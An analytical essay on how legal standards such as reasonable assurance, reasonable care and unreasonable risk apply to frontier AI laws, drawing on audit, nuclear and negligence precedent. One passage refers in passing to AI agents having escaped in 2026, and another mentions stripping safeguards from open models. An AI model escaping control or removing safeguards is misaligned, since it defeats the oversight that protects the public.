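Auditors have the most detailed account of reasonable assurance. International Standard on Auditing 200 (ISA 200) requires an auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that a company's financial statements contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to influence the people who rely on them. ISA 200 calls this a high but not absolute level of assurance, because most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Auditors check samples instead of every transaction, accounts contain estimates about the future, and people who commit fraud may forge documents to hide it.

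The standard ties the phrase to audit risk, the risk that an auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. An auditor has reasonable assurance once the evidence has reduced this risk to an acceptably low level. Textbooks often write it as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it. If an auditor puts inherent risk at 50 percent and control risk at 40 percent, there is a 20 percent chance that the accounts are materially misstated before the audit. To bring audit risk down to 5 percent, a common figure in teaching examples, the auditor needs tests that would miss no more than a quarter of such misstatements. ISA 200 does not prescribe 5 percent or any other figure, and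 auditors may express the whole assessment in words.

The profession also has a weaker grade, called limited assurance. An accountant who reviews accounts instead of auditing them mostly questions managers and looks for odd patterns in the figures, then reports that nothing came to light to suggest a material misstatement. An auditor states positively that the accounts are fairly presented. Reasonable assurance therefore has a lower limit as well as an upper one. If SB 1047 had borrowed both grades, a developer whose testers had spent a week looking for dangerous behaviour and found none would have known that this probably counted only as limited assurance.

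### Nuclear reactors and medical devices

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can license a reactor to operate only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering public health and safety. Opponents of particular plants have tried and failed to give the phrase a stricter meaning, which has helped settle what it requires.

*North Anna Environmental Coalition v. NRC* (1976) concerned a site in Virginia where builders found a geological fault after work had begun. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, the main question was whether the fault was "capable", which broadly meant that it had moved at least once in the past 35,000 years or repeatedly in the past 500,000. The coalition argued that reasonable assurance required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this, noting that the licensing board had read the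 phrase as requiring a clear preponderance of the evidence. The power company had to establish a negative, that the fault had not moved recently, but geologists can support such a claim with physical evidence, for example by dating undisturbed layers that lie across a fault.

Corrosion had thinned the steel shell around the reactor at Oyster Creek in New Jersey. When the operator applied to renew its license, local groups argued that it should have to show with 95 percent confidence that the shell was still thick enough. In 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to equate reasonable assurance with 95 percent or any other percentage. It said the finding depended on sound technical judgment about the particular case and on compliance with its regulations. A federal appeals court upheld the renewal in 2011. Engineers knew the minimum thickness the shell needed and could measure its actual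 thickness with ultrasound, so the Commission left only the degree of confidence to judgment.

American medical device law is closer in wording to SB 1047. Under a Food and Drug Administration regulation, 21 CFR 860.7, there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks. The evidence must also show "the absence of unreasonable risk of illness or injury". The June version of SB 1047 also combined "reasonable assurance" with "unreasonable risk", so the combination had a precedent in American law.

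The device regulation, however, contains three things SB 1047 lacked. It limits the assessment to the device's intended uses, with adequate directions and warnings, while SB 1047 was largely about uses that no developer intends. It weighs benefits against risks, whereas the bill did not specify whether a model's benefits counted. It also defines what evidence is acceptable, from well-controlled trials to well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and excludes isolated case reports and unsupported opinions.

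### Why regulators chose different words for Yucca Mountain

For decades the US government planned to bury spent nuclear fuel beneath Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission first proposed to judge the repository's long-term safety by "reasonable assurance". The Environmental Protection Agency preferred "reasonable expectation" because it worried that people would interpret "reasonable assurance" as they did for reactors and base their calculations on extreme worst cases. In 2001 both agencies adopted "reasonable expectation" for the period after the repository's closure, but the Commission kept "reasonable assurance" for the years when workers would be handling and storing the waste.

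Under the rules, reasonable expectation requires less than absolute proof, which is impossible to attain over such long periods. Analysts must consider the full range of defensible assumptions and may not leave out an important factor merely because it is hard to measure. The projections originally had to cover 10,000 years, and later rules extended them to a million. The government moved to abandon the project in 2010, and the Commission never ruled on the license, so nobody knows how it would have applied the phrase in a final decision.

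The choice suggests that regulators thought reasonable assurance was better suited to a plant that engineers could inspect and repair than to predictions that no one could check. Frontier models can resemble either case. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can watch how people use it, fix faults and withdraw it. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, people can copy and alter the model indefinitely and the developer cannot recall it, much as engineers could not easily reopen a sealed repository.

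### What frontier AI lacks

In all these fields, reasonable assurance requires strong evidence but not certainty, and it does not depend on a fixed percentage. That core meaning would carry over to AI. But nuclear engineers and auditors can apply the phrase fairly predictably because of things outside the definition that frontier AI mostly lacks.

To judge whether they have reasonable assurance, auditors can study thousands of past audits, including ones that missed a fraud, and reactor engineers can study decades of operating records. A frontier AI developer is usually assessing a new model that a stronger one will soon replace. Results from older models help, but the abilities that matter most are often ones those models lacked.

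Engineers also know the main ways in which a steel shell can fail, and can measure how fast it corrodes. Much less is known about how models fail. A letter to the Assembly's speaker on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to implement SB 1047 "significantly underdeveloped". One reason, according to the Assembly committee's figures, is that a small amount of retraining could alter how a model behaves. Leaked and possibly unreliable specifications put GPT-4's training data at about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. OpenAI said that its models' behaviour began to change after retraining on as few as 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. On those figures, the new data would be about one part in 65 million of the original.

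There was also no established expert regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can base a finding on "sound technical judgment" because it employs engineers to exercise that judgment and publishes its reasons, so later applicants know what to expect. The Frontier Model Division would have started with no staff or past decisions, and it would have advised the attorney general but not approved protocols.

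Nuclear regulators once worked with little experience too. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court considered a permit to build an experimental reactor near Detroit, whose type had very little operating history. The Court allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to make a provisional safety finding before construction and a more definite one before operation. SB 1047 would have answered much of the catch-22 objection if it had similarly required a modest assurance about the developer's plans before training and a stronger one about the model before release. The Detroit reactor also shows the limits of such findings, since part of its fuel melted in 1966 after it was allowed to operate, though nobody was hurt.

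### The charge that developers had to prove a negative

Many opponents of SB 1047 went further than calling it unclear and said that complying with it was impossible. Their argument runs as follows.

1. The bill required a developer to prove that its model would never help to cause a catastrophe.
2. No amount of testing can prove this about a frontier model.
3. Therefore no developer of a frontier model could comply.

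Caltech researchers who opposed the bill called this kind of guarantee "virtually impossible" in a letter quoted by Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose commentary CalChamber (2024) cited in its campaign against the bill, objected that developers would have to "predict every possible use of their model". *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said that vague requirements made the bill "impossible to navigate".

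The Caltech researchers were right that testing cannot provide such a guarantee. Brookings accepted this in its defence of the bill, writing that the capabilities of frontier language models are "quite difficult to fully elicit" and that good methods for doing so were still being developed.

The argument misstates what the bill required. As Brookings replied, when the Caltech letter appeared the bill required reasonable assurance and expressly said that this did not mean full or practical certainty. After the June amendments, the developer had to rule out only unreasonable risks. It is also common to have to support a negative claim with evidence. The owners of the North Anna plant did so for a geological fault, device makers do so for unreasonable risks of injury, and auditors do so whenever they conclude that accounts contain no material misstatement.

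Opponents had some reason to misread the bill. The February draft did say "exclude the possibility", though it qualified the phrase with "reasonably". Even the Assembly committee, which supported the bill, wrote that the original developer was "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of a model that others had retrained up to a certain limit. The committee added, "It is not clear that this is possible."

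The risk of a perjury charge made the stricter reading more alarming. A senior officer had to certify the developer's compliance under penalty of perjury, and Andreessen Horowitz argued that officers might face criminal liability for leaving out a severe but unlikely outcome. Brookings answered that perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, and quoted Wiener's statement that "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury." An officer who honestly reported weak evidence would therefore have been fairly safe from prosecution, though the company might still have failed to meet the duty.

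A weaker version of the objection still holds. The bill required strong evidence that a model's risk was not unreasonable, and the tests available in 2024 might not have provided it for the most capable models, so some developers might have been unable to comply honestly. A supporter can answer that the duty is meant to have this effect, since a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous should wait until it can. That answer justifies a demanding standard, but it leaves unclear how much evidence the company would need before going ahead, which was the complaint in the Andreessen Horowitz letter.

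The surviving objection is most persuasive for models with published weights. The June version required the assurance to cover copies modified by other people, including copies retrained with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. According to Brookings, a determined person could at that time remove the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that published its weights could therefore hardly rely on safeguards, and would have had to show that the model could do little harm without them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (June 2024) warned of a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". That prediction was reasonable for open models with dangerous abilities, though supporters of the bill might have welcomed the result.

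The dispute continued after the wording changed. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) acknowledged that the bill now required reasonable care, but quoted eight members of Congress who said it was "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes". The signatories mainly objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, and rewording the degree of confidence required of developers could not have resolved that objection.

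### How people read the phrase

Like the critics who treated reasonable assurance as a guarantee, many investors have wanted absolute assurance from auditors. For a 1994 article in the *Journal of Accountancy*, Marc Epstein and Marshall Geiger asked 246 American investors how much assurance auditors should give that accounts contain no material misstatement. Forty-seven percent wanted absolute assurance against misstatements caused by error, and more than 70 percent wanted it against those caused by fraud. Auditors had by then been working to the standard of reasonable assurance for many years.

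Later research found a similar gap. In 2001, John McEnroe and Stanley Martens found that individual investors expected more of an audit than audit partners did in several areas, including the detection of fraud. Glen Gray and colleagues held focus groups in 2011 with finance directors, bankers, analysts, private investors and auditors. Participants were often unclear about how much assurance a standard audit report was meant to give.

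These studies concern audits, and none of them tested how judges or engineers would apply "reasonable assurance" to an AI model. Epstein and Geiger also measured what investors wanted, which may differ from what they thought the phrase meant. Still, the studies make it likely that the public would take a promise of reasonable assurance about AI to be stronger than the law intended. Investors were more likely to demand certainty about fraud than about error, even though fraud is harder for an auditor to find because someone is trying to hide it. Deliberate misuse of an AI model presents a similar difficulty, since attackers look for whatever the developer's tests missed.

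## Reasonable care

In August 2024 California legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout SB 1047. The old wording required a developer to be confident about its model, while the new wording required it to act as a reasonable company would in the circumstances, which is the ordinary test for negligence. Courts have applied that test since at least the 1830s. Their decisions have settled several points about the duty but not how much testing a frontier model needs, although supporters of the bill said the test's long history made the duty clear.

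### The August 2024 amendment

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the amended bill on August 15. Wiener said he had made the changes partly at Anthropic's request, SC Media reported. In a July 23 letter, Anthropic (2024) had objected that the state could seek large penalties from a company whose tests did not provide "reasonable assurance", even if its model had harmed nobody. Anthropic called AI safety a "nascent field" and said, as evidence, that its leaders had spent months drafting a safety framework and found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch.

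Besides a change of wording, Anthropic proposed that each company decide what to put in its own protocol. A court would consider the protocol's quality only after a catastrophe, as one factor in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

Legislators adopted part of this plan. Calvin explained the new wording in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. The amendments also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred. In a second letter, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the result as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

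The final text required reasonable care in testing a model, in choosing its safeguards and in making its actions traceable. The California Legislature listed four things a court could consider in deciding whether a developer had taken such care:

1. the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
2. how faithfully the developer followed it
3. whether the protocol was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers of comparably powerful models, both as written and in practice
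4. the quality and rigor of the developer's work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risk of critical harm

From the list, a developer would have known what evidence to keep, but less clearly how good it had to be, because "quality" and "rigor" are as open to judgment as "reasonable". Opponents in Congress acknowledged in a letter on the House Science Committee Democrats' website that the amendments had brought "additional flexibility and clarity". The two can conflict, because a more flexible duty is usually harder to predict.

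### How care differs from assurance

A developer can be careful and still lack assurance that its model is safe. Suppose a company runs every established test for whether its model helps people make biological weapons, then hires virologists to devise harder ones. The model does poorly on some of the tests and alarmingly well on others, and the virologists disagree about whether it would help a real attacker. The company has tested carefully but cannot honestly claim to be confident that the model is safe. The new wording leaves open the hardest decision, whether the company may release the model, because that would depend on whether a reasonable company would do so with such mixed results.

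A developer can also be in a position to give reasonable assurance without having taken reasonable care. Suppose it releases a model without testing it, and a government laboratory then examines the model thoroughly and finds that it can do nothing dangerous. The developer can now give reasonable assurance based on the laboratory's findings.

Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* called reasonable care "a more relaxed standard". It is more relaxed for a careful company with mixed results, which might have met a duty of care but could not have met a duty of assurance, but not for a careless company that got good results by luck. The amendment also relaxed the bill less than the new wording suggests, because it kept the separate ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk.

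### Weighing the cost of a precaution

The best-known account of reasonable care comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the barge broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The attendant who might have saved it had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, quotes Hand's conclusion that liability depends on whether "B is less than L multiplied by P":

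B < P × L

A precaution rarely removes a risk entirely, so economists take P to mean how much the precaution would reduce the probability of harm. Suppose a developer could delay a new model for a month of outside testing at a cost of $20 million, and the harm it fears would cost $500 million. Since $20 million is 4 percent of $500 million, the developer is negligent to skip the testing only if it would have cut the probability of harm by more than 4 percentage points.

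Experts could easily disagree about whether the formula requires the delay. One might think the tests would reduce the chance of harm from 10 percent to 3 percent. That 7-point reduction is worth $35 million, so the formula requires the delay. Another might expect the tests to reduce the chance from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. That reduction is worth $7.5 million, so the developer may reasonably skip the tests. The experts reach opposite answers because they start from different estimates of the danger, even though the second expects the tests to remove a larger share of the risk. There is no record of past disasters to show which of them is wrong.

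A larger potential loss can settle that dispute. If the harm would kill 10,000 people, and a court values each life at $10 million, which is near the figures US agencies use, the loss is $100 billion. The tests are then worth their cost if they cut the probability of harm by more than 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000. The developer would then have to delay under either expert's estimate. The same would be true if the experts disagreed only about whether the tests would prevent one disaster in 1,000 releases or one in 4,000. But the formula would give no clear answer if their estimates ranged from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

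Rinehart (2024), in *California’s SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, illustrated this problem with an extreme case from a blog commenter, who valued the world economy at $100 trillion and assumed a 10 percent chance that AI would destroy it. The commenter argued that the formula would then justify any precaution costing up to $10 trillion. That is true only if the precaution removes the whole risk. A precaution that reduced the chance from 10 percent to 9.9 percent would be worth $100 billion. That is still an unreasonable amount to require a company to spend on so small an improvement, so the formula fails in extreme cases even with the arithmetic corrected. The commenter conceded that real lawsuits would concern smaller harms, since nobody would be left to sue after the largest one.

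Courts seldom do this calculation anyway. Richard Posner, a judge and a leading advocate of the economic approach, acknowledged in a 1987 opinion that the parties usually don't give a jury the figures it would need. Scholars also disagree about how much authority the formula has. Jaeger cites one who found that no state defines negligence by it, and another who found that judicial opinions in most states recognize it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of accident law, lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the "primary factors" in judging care, but has no instruction to multiply them. A jury judging a developer would therefore be more likely to weigh these factors roughly than to calculate a threshold.

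### Custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

When nobody can quantify a risk, a court can look at what other companies do. A widespread practice is evidence that a precaution is affordable and that people in the industry think it worthwhile. If nearly every developer tests whether its models can help users make nerve agents before releasing them, one that doesn't will have trouble explaining why. But custom is only evidence, as The T.J. Hooper, another case about boats, established most clearly.

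In March 1928 the *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs nearby had heard a broadcast weather warning and taken shelter, but these two had no working radio receivers. Their owners could point out that few tug companies supplied receivers. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand, writing for the appeals court, still held the owners liable. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A radio set was cheap and would have protected valuable cargo and the crews.

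Under SB 1047, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, a comparison with competitors' protocols would not have been conclusive. If all the leading developers had neglected an inexpensive safeguard, the state could have argued that all of them were careless, but it would have needed another basis for saying that the safeguard was necessary. This was easy in *The T.J. Hooper* because everyone understood what a storm does to a barge and what a radio costs. With a frontier model, the argument would have depended on probability estimates on which experts disagree.

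Courts have traditionally given professional custom more weight in medicine. A doctor who follows accepted practice is usually considered to have taken reasonable care, because jurors know too little to second-guess that practice. But in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a woman in her early thirties a simple, harmless test for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. American courts have mostly declined to treat software developers as professionals in this sense, so an AI company that followed industry practice should expect to be treated like the tug owners rather than like a doctor.

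### Do centuries of precedent make the term clear?

Supporters of SB 1047 argued that "reasonable care" needed no further definition because every company already has to take it. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* calls it "an extremely common legal standard" and argues that the bill gave developers more clarity than existing accident law. Mowshowitz added that the obvious alternatives were worse for developers. The state could prescribe every test and precaution, or it could make a company pay for any harm its model caused, however careful the company had been.

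The precedents answer some of the complaints about the bill. They establish that reasonable care is not a guarantee, so a developer does not have to prove its model safe, and that sincerity is no defence. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the cottages burned down. He argued that he had acted to the best of his own judgment, but the court held him to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence. The same argument would fail for a developer that ignored its safety team because its chief executive honestly thought the danger was exaggerated.

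Precedent gives less guidance on what a careful developer must do. No court has decided what care a frontier developer must take to prevent a catastrophe, and Colorado's short-lived duty of reasonable care produced no ruling either. Mowshowitz, though a supporter, accepted that "reasonable care" ultimately means "whatever judges and juries decide it means" after hearing arguments and expert testimony.

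It is also unclear how far the duty already applies to developers. In an ordinary negligence case, an injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty to prevent the injury. Courts often hesitate to hold a manufacturer responsible for a stranger's crime. Anthropic gave the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack, for which courts would rightly not blame the laptop's maker. It argued that AI developers are different because they can train a model to refuse to help. That is a good reason to impose the duty, but a court might not have accepted it without a statute. In its August letter, Anthropic said one benefit of SB 1047 was that it clarified accident law on this point, which suggests that the existing law was uncertain.

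Courts usually judge reasonable care after an accident, when they know which precaution was missing. Under SB 1047, auditors would have had to assess every year whether a developer was taking reasonable care against disasters that had not happened. SC Media quoted a manager at a cybersecurity company who asked about the new wording, "Who evaluates this?" Anthropic thought the arrangement could produce well-defined standards for auditors if the state handled it well, but worried that audits might otherwise neglect the main safety issues.

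The critics' point about harms that have not yet happened has weakened since 2024. After AI agents escaped in 2026, a developer can hardly claim that such an event is unforeseeable. It is still much less clear what would have been enough to prevent one.

### Experiments on what people find reasonable

Judges and juries give "reasonable care" its content, so it matters how people decide what is reasonable. *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) compares three possibilities: people might treat the reasonable amount of something as the average, the ideal, or a mixture of the two.

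Tobia ran three online experiments, with 48, 59 and 217 participants. In the first, participants gave the reasonable quantity of 20 everyday things, such as hours of television a day, and Tobia compared their answers with the average and ideal quantities given by other people in an earlier study. The mean reasonable answer fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of the 20 items. In the second experiment, participants imagined that they were jurors, and the same pattern held for 18 of the 20 items. The third used 13 quantities closer to real legal disputes, and separate groups estimated the average, ideal, reasonable and legally reasonable amounts. The legally reasonable answer fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13. For example, one group estimated that defendants wait 17 weeks on average for a criminal trial, another put the ideal wait at 7 weeks, and another judged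 about 10 weeks legally reasonable.

One item in the third experiment resembles the problem of AI safety. It asked participants what share of its profits a carmaker spends on additional safety features. Their mean estimate was 13 percent for the average share and 22 percent for the ideal share. Participants who had read about jurors and legal liability put the legally reasonable share at 18 percent, between the two, while those asked simply for a reasonable share said 32 percent. The 32 percent figure was an exception to the general pattern and may be a chance result in a small group, but it suggests that people's demands on a company can depend on whether they are thinking as jurors.

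Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, repeated the study with 2,351 people in ten countries and 33 questions. In every country except India, the median answer for what was legally reasonable was between the average and the ideal, or equal to one of them, for at least 85 percent of the questions. In India this was true for only 30 percent, about what chance would produce. The researchers conclude that people in many countries share a core idea of reasonableness.

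People who shared an idea of what is reasonable still gave different answers. The median Italian thought it legally reasonable to hold 20 loud events a year at a football field near a quiet neighborhood, while the median American thought 10 and the median Pole 6. People apparently start from what they believe is normal and adjust it towards what they think is right, so juries with different beliefs about normal practice can reach different verdicts. Most jurors don't know what normal practice is for frontier AI and would have to learn it from the two sides' experts. The studies report only means and medians, not how much people within each group disagreed, which is what a developer trying to predict a verdict would most want to know.

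Jaeger tested the Hand formula more directly. In the first experiment, as Tobia and colleagues describe it, 99 Americans judged whether defendants in accident cases had been negligent. Some learned that 90 percent of people in the defendant's position would have taken a precaution, and others that only 10 percent would have. Jaeger also varied whether the precaution was worth its cost under the formula. What other people would have done affected the verdicts, but the costs and benefits had no effect. A second experiment gave the same result. The instructions to participants may have encouraged this result, because they mentioned "ordinary care" and an "ordinarily prudent" person, but real jury instructions use much the same language.

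If real jurors think this way, a developer's best defence would be that its competitors did no more than it did. That defence failed in *The T.J. Hooper*, which was decided by judges rather than a jury. Legal training seems to make some difference. When Jaeger tried the materials on a small class of law and economics students, nearly all applied the formula. But when another survey asked more than 600 American law professors what should inform judgments of reasonableness, 84 percent accepted or leaned towards custom, 70 percent towards what is good or fair, and only 40 percent towards efficiency. *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (Tobia 2026) likewise concludes that the evidence counts against the idea that ordinary people judge reasonableness by intuitive cost-benefit analysis.

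Knowing the outcome also changes people's judgments. Tobia and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which mock jurors assessed therapists who had judged how dangerous a patient was. 24 percent of jurors found the therapist negligent when told that the patient had later become violent, compared with 6 percent when told there had been no violence and 9 percent when told nothing about the outcome. AI developers also have to predict danger from incomplete signs, and a jury would usually hear the case after serious harm had occurred. SB 1047's requirement to keep detailed test records would have helped both sides show what the developer knew at the time, though it might not have removed the bias.

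### Where industry custom now stands

If courts and jurors rely heavily on custom, the duty of care will become clearer as developers settle into common practices. Developers have begun to do so. Anthropic noted in a July 2024 letter that 16 companies had promised that May to publish safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish them. A large developer without a framework would now look careless to almost any court.

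There is much less agreement on what a framework should contain. In August 2024 Anthropic wrote that some companies had still not adopted one and that others had been vague about theirs. SB 53 lets developers choose their own danger thresholds, so a court comparing several frameworks could find that every developer tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, but that each would stop a release at a different result. The court could then say with some confidence that a developer should have tested, but not how the developer should have responded to an ambiguous result.

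In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary standards already have potential legal force, because American courts look to reasonable practice and not merely common practice. On this view, a court could use the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as evidence of what a careful developer does, even if few developers follow it. This is a sound reading of *The T.J. Hooper*, but the argument rests on cases from other industries, and no court has yet applied it to a frontier developer.

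Kierans and colleagues also think the guide needs strengthening. Among other changes, they want it to include detailed templates for good governance and to require developers to document how they trade one risk against another. They contrast AI with aviation software, where the DO-178C standard requires developers to document their work throughout the software's life so that regulators can audit it. An auditor can check whether an aviation company has produced those records, but under today's AI guidance would more often have to judge whether a developer had thought hard enough about a risk.

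Custom is hardest to establish for models that companies use only internally. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may run their most advanced systems internally for long periods, partly to speed up their own research, without regulators seeing what they do. Competitors cannot see it either, so each company may develop its own practices. If one of these systems caused a disaster, the court might not learn what the industry's practice was until the trial.

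In 2024 Anthropic expected that best practices might be settled enough for detailed rules in "as little as 2-3 years", and the two-year mark passed in August 2026. California's agencies have since proposed that the state set baseline standards itself. Until it does, developers' published frameworks will probably be the main evidence of custom. This gives developers a reason to write them cautiously, since a company that promises an ambitious safeguard and then omits it has supplied evidence against itself. If every company reasons this way, the industry's custom will be undemanding, and courts will have to decide, as Hand did with the tugs, whether the whole industry's practice falls short of reasonable care.

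## Unreasonable risk and acceptable risk

Under a standard of unreasonable or acceptable risk, even a careful developer can break the law, because compliance depends on the danger that remains after testing and safeguards. A risk is unreasonable if it is too great to justify, and acceptable if it meets criteria that a developer or regulator set in advance. New York legislators passed a ban on unreasonable risk and then withdrew it. The European Union has developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, which a regulator can challenge. British safety inspectors have quantified tolerable risk for decades.

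### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of ...". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. Deploying a model included using it as well as offering it to others, with exceptions for training and testing, so the ban would have covered a company that ran a dangerous model only for its own purposes.

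Under New York's bill, the attorney general could have acted before a disaster occurred, either by asking a court to stop a violation or by suing for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Like SB 1047, the bill did not define "unreasonable risk".

Commentators disagreed about whose opinion of the risk would count. The ban did not mention the developer's opinion, so a court would more likely have decided for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, with the company's tests as part of the evidence. But MultiState described the ban as covering a model that "the developer determines" would create such a risk, and Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* similarly read it as forcing companies to act on their own test results. On that reading, a company that sincerely but foolishly thought its model safe would not have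 broken the law.

Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to determine what the phrase meant. The attorney general would have chosen whom to sue, a considerable power under such an open-ended standard, but a judge would have made the final decision on what the phrase meant.

The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, called the standard "subjective" and argued that open-source developers cannot foresee every misuse of their models. The bill partly met this objection by limiting when harm that another person caused with a model counted against the developer. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and a different design, security measure or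 safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The last condition reintroduced the developer's conduct into a test that was supposed to be about risk. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and every known safeguard fails once someone retrains the model. The company could argue that no alternative design would have prevented an attack, so the harm did not count, even though the lack of a working safeguard is what made the model so dangerous. The state could answer that keeping the weights private would have been a security measure. The text did not settle which argument was right.

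### How the ban disappeared

In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire RAISE Act with the wording of California's SB 53, as Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an…*. Legislators won some changes to her proposal, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but did not get the ban restored, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Hochul signed the June text on December 19 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. New York governors often sign bills on condition that the legislature amends them soon afterwards.

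The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the act's operative provisions with new ones that closely follow California's and set no limit on the risk a model may pose. A large developer must describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy", but the law does not require any particular decision. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that it removed the ban.

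The June text was due to take effect 90 days after the governor signed it, and that date fell about a week before the amendment. The ban therefore seems to have been in force for a few days in March. The amendment postponed it until January 1, 2027, the day the replacement text takes effect, so a court is unlikely ever to interpret the June text.

Hochul gave vagueness as her reason, but she was describing the whole bill and did not single out the ban. In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, she wrote that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Newsom had made no such complaint about the wording of SB 1047. If specificity had been Hochul's only concern, legislators could have listed factors for a court to weigh or told a regulator to define the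 phrase. The amendment created an office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules, which could have defined it, but the ban was already gone by then.

Others thought the governor had given in to lobbying. Fox News reported that Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, blamed "Big Tech and VC bullies". Lapowsky described an advertising campaign against Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor, run by a political group that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president had funded. One of her sources guessed that the group had "scared" Hochul. Hochul's spokesperson replied that campaign donations have no effect on government decisions. The two explanations could both be true, since companies that dislike a duty have an incentive to call it unclear.

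Lapowsky also pointed out that Hochul's version would not stop a company from releasing a model that failed the company's own tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, similarly criticized SB 53, writing that a company has no duty to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. That is slightly too strong, because under both states' laws a company that promises in its framework to withhold a model above some threshold can face a penalty for breaking the promise. However, the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the ban, New York could have acted against a dangerous release even if the company's framework allowed it.

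### Setting acceptance criteria in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which are risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation.

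The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, provides a procedure for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to keeping systemic risks "acceptable".

A signatory first writes acceptance criteria into its safety framework. For most risks, it must define a series of measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present abilities. The framework must also describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when the company's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

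A company might test its models on 100 laboratory tasks relevant to biological weapons, decide that a model that completes 50 of them could give a novice serious help, and start a higher tier at that score. The company must justify the choice of 50 in its framework, but the Code contains no figure to compare it with.

The company then identifies the systemic risks of its new model and analyses each one. It must always examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

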